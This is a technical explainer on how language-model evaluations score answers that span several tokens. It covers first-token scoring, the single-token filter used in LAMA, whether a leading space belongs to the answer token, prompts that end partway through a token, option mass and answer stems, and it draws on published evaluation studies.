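# Scoring multi-token answers in prompt-based evaluations of language models

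## How a language model scores an answer of several tokens

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a word, part of a word, a space or a single character. In a prompt-based evaluation, the evaluator gives the model a text, called the prompt, and either reads the probabilities the model assigns to particular answers or lets the model write a continuation and judges the result. After "The capital of France is", the right answer, "Paris", is a single token in most vocabularies. Many answers are longer. A person's full name, for example, usually takes several tokens, so the evaluator has to decide which of them to look at and how to combine them. That decision can change whether the model counts as right, which of two models looks better, and which part of a network appears responsible for an answer.

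### Tokens and tokenizers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. One widely used method is byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in a draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*. The method starts with single characters (in practice, bytes), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times and ends with a vocabulary of some 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words become one token, and rarer words become several.

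In the ordinary version of this procedure, merges stop at word boundaries, so a two-word name takes at least two tokens, however famous the name is. The space before a word is usually part of the word's token. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" after a space is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". Tokenizers tend to split numbers into chunks of three digits, so a four-digit year takes two tokens. Other languages need more tokens than English because most tokenizers learn their merges from mostly English text. Jurafsky and Martin give a Spanish sentence from a recipe whose 16 words become 33 tokens, while its English translation has 14 words and 18 tokens. The Spanish word "hondo" (deep) splits into "h" and "ondo", so an evaluator who read only the first token of that answer would see only the letter "h".

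The number of tokens in an answer depends on the tokenizer as well as the answer, and it can change between versions of one model. Anthropic warned users moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 that the new tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. Two models with different tokenizers may also have different first tokens for the same name, such as "Sullivan" for one and "Sull" for the other. Their first-token scores are then for predictions of two different pieces of text.

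### From logits to probabilities

At each position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

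Every logit enters the sum in the softmax's denominator, so a token's probability can fall even if its own logit stays the same, because another token's logit has risen. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. A logit is therefore meaningful only relative to other logits at the same position, which is why some evaluations report the difference between two of them.

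A model produces a longer answer by repeating the same procedure. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The most likely next token might be "Charles". After "Charles" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" might now be the most likely. The model never computes a single score for "Charles Darwin", so anyone who wants one has to combine the probabilities of the separate tokens.

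### An invented example

The numbers below are invented, for an imaginary model given the prompt "Helen Keller's teacher was". The true answer is Anne Sullivan, often called Annie. Each first name or surname is one token, and the model adds nothing after "Frank", "Sullivan" or "Jones".

| Text so far | Probability of the next token |
|---|---|
| Helen Keller's teacher was | Anne 0.40, Mary 0.30, Annie 0.15, Sullivan 0.05, all others 0.10 |
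| Helen Keller's teacher was Anne | Frank 0.60, Sullivan 0.30, all others 0.10 |
| Helen Keller's teacher was Annie | Sullivan 0.90, all others 0.10 |
| Helen Keller's teacher was Mary | Jones 0.50, all others 0.50 |

The chain rule of probability turns such a table into a score for a whole answer. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₘ,

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | prompt, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁).

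The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. For "Anne Sullivan", the token probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, so the answer's probability is 0.12. Evaluators usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately. The sum is the full-answer log-probability, which in this example is ln 0.40 + ln 0.30, or about −0.92 − 1.20 = −2.12.

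Strictly, the product is the probability that the continuation begins with these tokens, whatever follows them. The probability of "Charles Darwin" may therefore include continuations such as "Charles Darwin's grandfather". The invented example avoids this problem with its rule about where answers end. With a real model, the evaluator has to deal with it, for instance by including an end marker or a line break in the answer.

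### Teacher forcing and free generation

Getting the factor 0.30 requires "Anne" to be in the text, and either the evaluator or the model can put it there. In teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the reference answer's earlier tokens and reads the probability of the later ones. The term comes from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model always receives the correct history rather than its own last guess. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, right or wrong.

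Teacher forcing can score an answer in a single run of the model, called a forward pass. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their evaluation software, lm-eval, does this. The program joins the prompt and answer, drops the answer's last token because nothing after it needs a prediction, and runs the model on the result. For "Anne Sullivan", the input is "Helen Keller's teacher was Anne". Each position in the network draws only on the text up to that point, so the run yields a next-token prediction at every position. The program then adds the logarithms of the probabilities of "Anne" after "was" and "Sullivan" after "Anne".

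Free generation takes a forward pass for each new token and needs a rule for choosing it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. The program can adjust these probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy vocabulary, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. They note that most practical uses of language models rely on sampling, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. An evaluator who samples must account for answers that vary from run to run. At temperature 1, the invented model would print "Anne Sullivan" in 12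 of every 100 runs on average.

Supplying the earlier tokens of the reference answer can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the reference answer is "Annie Sullivan" and the evaluator scores only the surname. Under teacher forcing, "Sullivan" ranks first after "Annie", with a probability of 0.90. But greedy decoding would not produce "Annie Sullivan", because "Annie" ranks only third among the possible first tokens. The 0.90 is the probability of "Sullivan" once "Annie" is in place, and doesn't measure whether the model would write "Annie" itself.

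### What an evaluation may call correct

With these pieces in place, "the model got it right" can mean several different things:

- The first token of the reference answer ranks first after the prompt. This is a form of first-token scoring, which judges an answer only by the first token of the reference.
- The full reference answer has a higher probability than a foil, a wrong answer that the evaluator has chosen for comparison.
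- Every token of the reference answer ranks first under teacher forcing.
- The text that the model freely generates names the right thing.

Comparing an answer with a foil shows only which of the two the model rates as more probable. A model that gives "Charles Darwin" a probability of one in a thousand still passes if it gives the foil, "Alfred Wallace", a lower one. Multiple-choice tests often extend the comparison to a whole list of answers. Biderman and colleagues describe the usual rule, which takes the answer string with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. This rule always selects an answer from the list, even when the model would have written something else in free generation.

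Requiring every token to rank first is far stricter. Biderman and colleagues call this exact match, and it shows whether greedy decoding would produce the reference answer without the evaluator having to generate any text. If the first reference token ranks first, greedy decoding picks it, so the model's own text is identical to the text that teacher forcing supplies. The same is true of each later token, as long as every token before it ranked first. If any reference token ranks lower, greedy decoding picks a different token and the model fails. Exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. A model that would write "Darwin" fails when the reference is "Charles Darwin", though a human marker would accept its answer.

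Judging the generated text by its meaning avoids that unfairness but raises a difficulty that Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two wordings agree are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Evaluators respond by restricting the permitted answers, using a model to grade answers, or paying people to read them. Each option has drawbacks; for example, model graders have known flaws, and expert readers are slow and expensive.

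The reference answer for the Helen Keller prompt is "Anne Sullivan". First-token scoring marks the model correct because the reference answer's first token, "Anne", has the highest probability, 0.40. Greedy generation also starts with "Anne", but the most likely next token is "Frank" at 0.60, with "Sullivan" at 0.30, so the model writes "Anne Frank", the name of the diarist, which is wrong. The two verdicts differ, although they come from the same probabilities, because first-token scoring leaves out what follows "Anne", and most of that probability leads to another person.

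### Why evaluators still read one token

Despite results like this, single-token scores have advantages. They need only one forward pass, whereas generation needs a pass for each token. They also avoid errors in parsing generated text, such as failing to extract the name from "Her teacher was the remarkable Anne Sullivan, who…". When all the permitted answers are single tokens, one pass scores them all. Biderman and colleagues point out that with longer answers, a list of *k* answers may need as many as *k* passes. The score is also continuous, so it reflects a fall in the correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.50, while a right-or-wrong mark does not change if that token still ranks first.

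These savings matter most in research on a model's internal workings, where one study may run the model many times. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 18 open models on 15 sets of retrieval tasks, in which the model has to find a fact, such as a city's name, in the preceding text. They altered the models' internal activations layer by layer and averaged the results of 100 such experiments for each task. They mainly used accuracy to measure whether a model could do a task, and added token probability because accuracy does not show how much more probable the top token is than the others.

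Some recent studies still score an answer by its first token alone. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, show a model eight worked examples of a relation, such as people and their universities, and take the next token as its answer to a ninth case. A university with a long name is therefore represented only by its first token. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, study evaluations that compare permitted answers at a single next-token position, a design they find in several maintained software packages. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already found that first-token scores on multiple-choice questions heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) actually write. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services do not disclose log-probabilities,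 so evaluators using those services can score only the generated text.

Variengien and Winsor built their tasks so that each question about a given text had a different single-token answer, and they wrote automatic tests to enforce this condition. The next token is therefore enough to show which question the model has answered. The Helen Keller prompt does not meet this condition, because a right answer and a wrong one both begin with "Anne".

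## Deciding which answers to include and accept

An evaluator can avoid most of the trouble with multi-token answers by keeping only the questions whose reference answer the tokenizer encodes as a single token. Much early research on what language models know used this filter, and some researchers still use it in 2026. The filter makes scoring easier, but it also changes which facts the test covers.

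### The single-token rule in LAMA

The best-known filtered test is LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* LAMA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, born-in, Florence) and turns it into a sentence with a gap ("Dante was born in ___"). The model ranks the words of a fixed vocabulary as fillers. The main score is the share of facts for which the right object ranks first.

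Petroni and colleagues kept only facts whose object is a single token. They dropped two of the five relations from one of their sources because most of the objects were longer. Generating several tokens requires extra settings, such as how many partial answers to track and how to correct for length, and they argued that these settings "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". This was hardest with BERT, the strongest model in their comparison. BERT is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, and there was no settled method for generating a phrase with such a model.

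Petroni and colleagues also had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared, to make the models comparable. ELMo's vocabulary had about 800,000 tokens and BERT's had about 30,000, and in a larger vocabulary the right token has to outrank more alternatives.

### What the filter removes

Whether an answer passes the filter depends on the model. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), who built a later test of factual knowledge called *BEAR*, give the example of "Togo". The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits the name into "To" and "go", but the version that ignores capitals keeps it whole. The filter would remove 32% of 194 UN member countries' names for the first version, 27% for the second and 88% for RoBERTa, a related model with a different tokenizer. Wiland and colleagues also counted how many of LAMA's facts, which had already passed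 the filter for the models of 2019, would be removed for two models outside the original comparison.

| Relation, with its Wikidata number | Removed for xlm-roberta-base | Removed for roberta-base |
|---|---|---|
| Continent (P30) | 74.46% | 80.21% |
| Capital (P36) | 45.80% | 89.76% |
| Official language (P37) | 30.85% | 45.13% |
| Musical instrument (P1303) | 58.69% | 100.00% |
| Mean | 31.73% | 62.86% |

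Filtering may have excluded some answers for RoBERTa because they were tokenized without a leading space. A name can be one token with that space and several without it, so evaluators who filter by token count should tokenize each answer with the space that follows the prompt.

Wiland and colleagues describe how evaluators comparing several models usually keep only the answers that are single tokens for every model. Each added model can therefore exclude more answers.

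The filter leaves a biased sample of questions. With ordinary tokenizers, it removes every full personal name, every multi-word place name such as Buenos Aires, and the rarer one-word names. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point out in *KAMEL* that LAMA's answers are all very frequent words, so its geographical answers are often countries or large, well-known cities, and rarely villages. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better on objects that appeared more often in its training text, so a filtered test probably overstates how much a model knows about the relation as a whole.

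### Keeping the long answers

Researchers have tried several ways of doing without the filter. In *X-FACTR*, a test in 23 languages, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) let the model write the whole phrase. They included multi-token answers because more than 75% of the facts in their source database have them. A masked model can only fill in a number of tokens that is set in advance, so they gave it the same sentence with one gap, then two, and so on up to five for English, and took the version in which the model was most confident.

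The results partly support the worry about extra settings. With the simplest method, which fills all the gaps at once, a multilingual BERT got 22.40% of the single-token answers in English right and 5.57% of the longer ones. The method that did best on longer answers got 11.06% of them right, but only 9.29% of the single-token ones. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", the model's single-token prediction was "Spanish", and the more elaborate method replaced it with "his own words". Models that generate text from left to right, as nearly all current chatbots do, don't need the number of gaps set in advance, so LAMA's original reason for the filter is much weaker for them.

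For each fact, BEAR puts every candidate answer into the same sentence and picks the sentence with the highest log-probability, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. In one illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, ahead of Bandar Seri Begawan at −7.1, Thimphu at −8.4 and Buenos Aires at −9.8. Answers can have any length, although adding up log-probabilities can favour short ones, a problem covered in the later section on whole-answer scores. The result also depends on the list of candidates. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) ranked answers in a similar way, first with 303 candidates and then with 8,827. The average accuracy of its 16 models fell from 17% to 8.7% on the same questions. An evaluator who ranks answers should report the number of candidates and where they came from.

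KAMEL and WD-Known keep multi-token answers in the data. KAMEL covers 234 relations and has the model generate its answer after a few worked examples. On the 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA, OPT-13b had an F1 score of 52.90% on LAMA's facts and 23.99% on KAMEL's. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. WD-Known, by Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, has 3.99 million facts, of which 1.89 million have multi-token answers. Veseli and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could fill gaps in a database, where no one can know beforehand which missing answers have multiple tokens. They measured the share of facts BERT recovered while 90% of its predictions were right. For capitals, this share was 0.60 on LAMA and 0.01 on WD-Known. For native languages, it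 was 0.68 on LAMA and 0.61 on WD-Known.

Neither comparison isolates the filter's effect, because both newer datasets also ask about far more obscure subjects. Another experiment by Veseli and colleagues comes closer to isolating it. After extra training on questions about manufacturers, BERT answered "Xiao" where the right answer was "Xiaomi", which was not in its vocabulary. When they also expanded the vocabulary by up to 2,000 answers per relation, the share recovered for manufacturers rose from 0 to 0.15. At least some of the failures on long answers were therefore due to BERT's vocabulary and not to missing knowledge.

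### The filter in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have not settled on one practice. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other, for example whether a model that accepts two links in a chain of categories also accepts the conclusion. For each model family, the researchers drop any item whose key word takes several tokens. Of 1,091 chain items, 486 remain for Google's Gemma 3 and 307 each for Llama 3 and Qwen3. All 956 negation items remain for Gemma 3, and 856 remain for each of the other two. The paper reports these counts at every stage of filtering, which is good practice, and they show that Gemma 3 was scored on a different set of questions from the other two families.

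*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026), a study of how text in the prompt influences a model's answer, keeps a question only if the correct answer and at least one wrong answer are single tokens for Qwen3-4B. For multiple-choice questions, the wrong answer comes from the listed options. For another dataset, a second model generates it.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) instead divides the facts of an existing dataset into those with one-, two- and three-token answers and analyses each token position separately, using only cases that the model got right. For GPT-2 XL, this left 285 prompts for the first token of two-token answers and 2,190 for the second, which fits the earlier point that a token is easier to predict once the one before it is in place. In the models it examined, the first token of a multi-token answer also emerged at a much later layer than the tokens after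 it, a difference that a filtered dataset could not have shown.

### Which wordings to accept

Even a single-token answer can have several correct forms. One LAMA question is about the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes. BERT's top prediction was "Labour", but the reference was "Labor", so the model got no credit. An evaluator therefore needs a list of aliases for each answer. Jiang and colleagues took their aliases from Wikidata, as did Kalo and Fichtel. Wikidata lists "USA" and "the States" under the United States of America, for example. KAMEL has an average of 3.19 accepted labels per answer. Without the extra labels, OPT-13b's overall score on KAMEL falls from 17.62% to 16.08%.

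Such lists are never complete. Jiang and colleagues read more than 400 of their model's errors in three languages and found that about 3% were right answers missing from the list, such as "the Federal Republic of Germany" for Germany. The share can be much higher. In *Tomayto, Tomahto*, by Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), raters compared answers from reading-comprehension systems with reference answers they did not match exactly, and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Those systems were given the relevant passage and often differed from the reference only in wording, whereas the model in X-FACTR was usually wrong. Bulian and colleagues also found fewer equivalent answers for their weakest system than for two stronger ones, so an incomplete list may lower the scores of the best models most.

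Their rule for raters also works for building the list. An answer is acceptable if, given the question, it contains all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive. A fuller answer can therefore replace a short reference, but an answer that omits something important from the reference is not acceptable. Whether an omission matters depends on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but "rain" can't replace "infrequent rain" if the question is about the climate of Southern California.

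How much of a person's name an answer needs depends on the question. "Darwin" is enough for the author of *The Origin of Species*, but "Brontë" is not enough for the author of *Jane Eyre*, since three sisters of that name wrote novels. Middle names are usually optional, but only the initials distinguish George H. W. Bush from George W. Bush. A title like "Sir" seldom affects whether an answer is right, but it does affect the score, because a model about to write "Sir Isaac Newton" looks wrong to an evaluator who checks only the probability of "Isaac".

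In the invented example about Helen Keller's teacher, whether the right answer outscores "Anne Frank" depends on which aliases are included. "Anne Sullivan" has a probability of 0.12, half that of "Anne Frank" at 0.24. Adding "Annie Sullivan" (0.135) and "Sullivan" (0.05) brings the total for the right person to 0.305, above Anne Frank's. Shortening names to pass a single-token filter can make the right answer look less likely than it is. An evaluator who replaced "Anne Sullivan" with "Sullivan" would measure a probability of 0.05, mainly because this model is more likely to start with a first name.

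Some questions also have several right answers that are not aliases of each other. For example, Germany borders both Poland and Denmark. Petroni and colleagues removed the other valid answers they knew of from the ranking before looking for the one being tested. Without that step, an evaluator who looks only at the top token marks "Denmark" wrong when the reference is "Poland". Jiang and colleagues accept any valid answer. KAMEL tests for all of them, so a model that names four languages for Natalie Portman, three of which are among the five on record, gets 75% precision and 60% recall. BEAR includes only questions with one right answer. Accepting any valid answer suits a test of whether the model knows something true about the subject, while KAMEL's method suits a test of whether its knowledge is complete.

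### When to filter, and what to report

Keeping only single-token answers does little harm when the evaluator invents the answers. For example, the template "[A] lent the car to [B]. The person who now has the car is" tests whether the model can follow who has the car, so any names will do. With single-token names, every prompt has the same length, each word is at the same position, and the probabilities of the right and wrong names can be compared directly. Researchers studying a network's internal circuits choose such names for these reasons. The names that pass the filter are mostly common ones, so it is worth running a small extra test with longer names before extending the result to names in general.

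When the answers are facts about the world, and the conclusion is about how well a model knows those facts, the evaluator should keep the long answers and score them whole. If the method can only handle one token, the conclusion should cover only facts with single-token answers. In either kind of study, an evaluator who filters should report:

- the number of items before and after filtering, for each model and each type of question;
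- the tokenizer, and whether the check included the space before the answer;
- each model's score on the items that survive for all models, next to its score on its own larger set;
- some examples of the removed items, and the scores on removed and kept items under a method that can handle both, such as free generation with an alias list.

If a model does much worse on the removed items, evaluators should not use the filtered score to represent the whole question type. They should also report the alias list, and if they add an alias after reading one model's output, they should rescore all the other models with it.

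## Finding the token the model would produce at the scored position

After deciding which answers to accept, the evaluator needs a target token for each one. The same visible text often has several tokens, so looking the answer up in the vocabulary is not enough. In the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a leading space is token 423, and the model gives each its own probability. An evaluator who reads the wrong one still gets a probability, but it may be for a token the model would almost never produce there. The right token depends on the text just before the scored position, where the evaluator reads the next-token probabilities.

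### The space before the answer

Multiple-choice tests often end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Researchers have either ended the prompt at the colon and read the probability of the token " D", or added a space to the prompt and read that of "D". Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) compared the two methods in *Mind the Gap*, testing 15 open models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

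All 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, 13 of them by a statistically significant margin. Most gains were small (Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%), but they changed which model scored highest. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space in the token. The largest gain on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. (The paper's text places this gain on the HellaSwag test, but its results table lists it under TruthfulQA.) Shuffling the order of the options, a better-known source of variation, changed Llama 3.1 8B's score by only about one point.

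A tokenizer given the whole text "Answer: D" produces " D", so the model has seldom seen a separate space token followed by a letter. There is also a reasonable case for scoring "D" without the space, since that is the token in the prompt's list of options, but the results suggest that matching the tokenizer's normal output matters more. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant.

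The evaluation program lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval) also keeps the space with the answer. Its page *lm base class* gives "hello" as an example prompt and " world", with the leading space, as the text to score.

Chat models need a different rule. A chat template puts markers around the user's message and the model's reply, and the reply often starts right after a marker or a line break, where no space belongs. According to its *Chat Templates* guide, lm-evaluation-harness therefore drops the space when it applies such a template. Guo and colleagues compared letters with and without the space on 240 reading questions put to Qwen3-4B in chat format. The letters with a space typically had a combined probability below one in ten billion, while the letters without one had nearly all the probability. Reading the wrong tokens is easy to miss because it doesn't always ruin a result. In this test,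 the two sets of tokens picked the same option on 96% of questions, and accuracy was 69.6% with the space and 72.1% without.

### Prompts that end inside a token

A prompt sometimes stops partway through a token that the tokenizer would have used for the complete text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the partial token problem in *Are you going to finish that?*, and a stray space at the end of a prompt is one case of it. In their example, the prompt ends with "natural language processin", and a small Llama 3.2 model gives the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer normally encodes " processing" as one token, so the model has learned in training to treat the separate pieces " process" and "in" as evidence that the word is not "processing".

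Most English prompts don't end inside a token. Tokens usually start with a space rather than end with one, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space ends at a token boundary. Chat prompts are mostly safe too, because special tokens separate the prompt from the reply. But Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, where writers join words into compounds, the figure ranged from 3% to 38%. For example, "Eigelb" (egg yolk) combines "Ei" and "gelb", but one tokenizer splits it into " E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt that ends with "Ei" ends inside "igel". In computer code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside tokens for six of the seven tokenizers.

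Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a prompt ends inside a token. They asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition, which stopped either just before a token or partway through it, after a complete word. When the text stopped inside the token, Qwen3-32B's accuracy in continuing it fell from 94% to 15% in Chinese, from 89% to 16% in German, and from 88% to 5% in code. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, and so treat an unusual split as stronger evidence against the right continuation.

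For generated answers, a repair called token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model start with the removed characters. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 99% in Chinese, 83% in German and 94% in code. Token healing always removes exactly one token, which is not always the right number. ByteSampler, a method that considers every valid token sequence covering the prompt, reached 100% in all three and needed at most about one extra forward pass. Some evaluators already use a similar repair. For example, *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for comparing tokenizers, drops the affected tokens at the end of the prompt and constrains generation until the model has reproduced their text. An evaluator who only reads probabilities can usually reword the prompt so that it ends at a token boundary.

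### From the finished prompt to the target token

A short procedure catches most of these mistakes. Guo and colleagues use it when measuring how much probability the first tokens of the permitted answers receive.

1. Render the prompt in full, exactly as the model will receive it, with the chat template's markers and any words that the evaluator has placed at the start of the reply.
2. Encode this prompt. Then join the prompt and the answer into one string and encode that.
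3. Check that the prompt's tokens appear unchanged at the start of the longer sequence. If they don't, the prompt ends inside a token, and the evaluator should change its ending and start again. Guo and colleagues record a missing value in this case, because a zero would look like a measurement.
4. Take the next token in the longer sequence. This is the target token.

For the prompt "Answer:" and the answer " D", the longer sequence is "Answer", ":" and " D". The prompt's tokens are unchanged, so the target is " D". If the prompt ends with a space, as in "Answer: ", its last token is a bare space. The complete text has no such token, so the check in step 3 fails.

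Numbers can behave differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that when the options were labelled 1 to 4, Llama 3.1 8B had the same accuracy, 62.2%, wherever they put the space, because its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. They scored the digit in both cases, but an evaluator who ends the prompt at the colon and follows the four steps gets the bare space as the target for every option. The space is the correct next token, but it can't be used to choose between the options because it is the same for all of them.

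Encoding an answer on its own can make the probability of its first token look too high or too low. Some tokenizers put a word-boundary marker in front of any text they encode, so "10" and "30" both begin with the same marker. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 items. For Mistral-7B, encoding the answers alone gave a first-token probability of 0.45, which was actually the probability of the marker. The correct figure was about 0.000004. For Phi-3-mini, with a different prompt, encoding the answers alone gave about 0.00000001, when the correct figure was 0.93.

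### Option mass

These probabilities are examples of option mass, the total probability that the model gives to the distinct first tokens of all permitted answers. Let *c* be the rendered prompt, O the set of permitted answers, and t₁(o | c) the first token of answer *o* when the tokenizer encodes it after *c*. Then the option mass μ(c) is

μ(c) = Σ p(t | c), summed over every token t in the set { t₁(o | c) : o ∈ O }.

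Because this is a sum over a set, it counts each token once, even if several answers begin with it. In the invented Helen Keller example, suppose the permitted answers are "Anne Sullivan", "Anne Frank" and "Mary Jones". The distinct first tokens are "Anne" at 0.40 and "Mary" at 0.30, so the option mass is 0.70. Counting "Anne" twice would give 1.10, but a probability can't exceed 1. Guo and colleagues show the same error with a real model, where counting a shared token five times turned an option mass of 0.997 into 4.985.

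Option mass is an upper limit on the total probability of the complete answers, provided no answer's tokens are the beginning of another's. The three complete names have a total probability of 0.51, and the remaining 0.19 of the option mass is the probability that the model names someone else called Anne or Mary. An evaluator can measure option mass before scoring anything, because it doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

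### When the model answers another question

Guo and colleagues tested option mass on a forecasting task. In the task, a reader model answers a multiple-choice question after seeing a short note about a passage, but not the passage itself. The forecasting model gets the note and the question and estimates how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Its prompt quotes the question, including the final instruction "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D.", and then asks for the forecast. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the five numbers at the start of the reply.

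Several of the models started by answering the quoted question. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When allowed to continue, the model wrote "A" and then its forecast, "50", one line after the scored position.

The remedy was an answer stem, which is text that the evaluator puts at the start of the model's reply. Researchers also call this prefilling. The stem was "Out of 100 such readers, about", followed by a space. The table gives the results for seven models on the same 64 questions.

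| Model | Median option mass, no stem | Questions on which an answer letter ranks first | Median option mass, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 95% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 1.000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 0.933 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% | 0.991 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.532 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.888 |

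Two more models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also started below 0.01 and rose above 0.99 with the stem.

The low figures have more than one cause. For the three Qwen3 models in the table, the instruction was responsible, since answer letters no longer ranked first on any question when Guo and colleagues deleted it from the quoted question. Mistral's and Falcon's chat templates leave out the final space, and the token that most often ranked first was that space. After the researchers added it, a digit ranked first on 63 of Mistral's 64 questions, and one of the five permitted numbers ranked first on 63 of Falcon's. Phi-3-mini had a further problem because all five numbers began with the same token without the stem.

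They then compared the forecasts with a reader's actual success on 240 passages. They measured AUC, the probability that a forecast for a reader who succeeded is higher than one for a reader who failed, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, AUC was 0.4929 without the stem and 0.6152 with it, a gain of 0.1223 (95% interval 0.0449 to 0.1993). Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.5231 to 0.6044. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.2544 for the Qwen3 models, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

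The exact wording of the stem mattered little, and "Number: " did about as well. Deleting the quoted instruction also raised the Qwen3 models' option mass above 0.999, but across four models its AUC was 0.05 lower than the stem's. A high option mass therefore does not show that the score measures what the evaluator wants. Generating the forecast also did worse than the stem in this case. The first permitted number in the model's own text had an AUC 0.08 lower, partly because Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages.

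### How renormalising hides the problem

Evaluators often renormalise the options' probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1. This makes the options easy to compare, but it removes the evidence that the model was about to write something else. The five numbers with a combined probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² then look like an ordinary forecast. Picking the most probable option hides the same evidence.

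In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The model was right 97.1% of the time when they compared only the option letters. When every token in the vocabulary could compete, the right letter ranked first on just 2.2% of questions, and any valid letter on 2.4%. With an answer stem, the right letter ranked first on 96.9%. The option-only score reflected a real ability to choose, but it didn't show that the model would normally start its reply with something else.

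*My Answer is C* (2024) reports an early case in which the hidden failure changed the score. Llama2-7b-Chat was instructed to give only a single letter, but on 51.4% of MMLU questions, the option with the most probable first token differed from the option in its written answer. Accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. The gap was smaller for more capable models of the time. Mixtral, for instance, had a mismatch on 9.0% of questions and scored 66.3% by written answer and 65.9% by first token.

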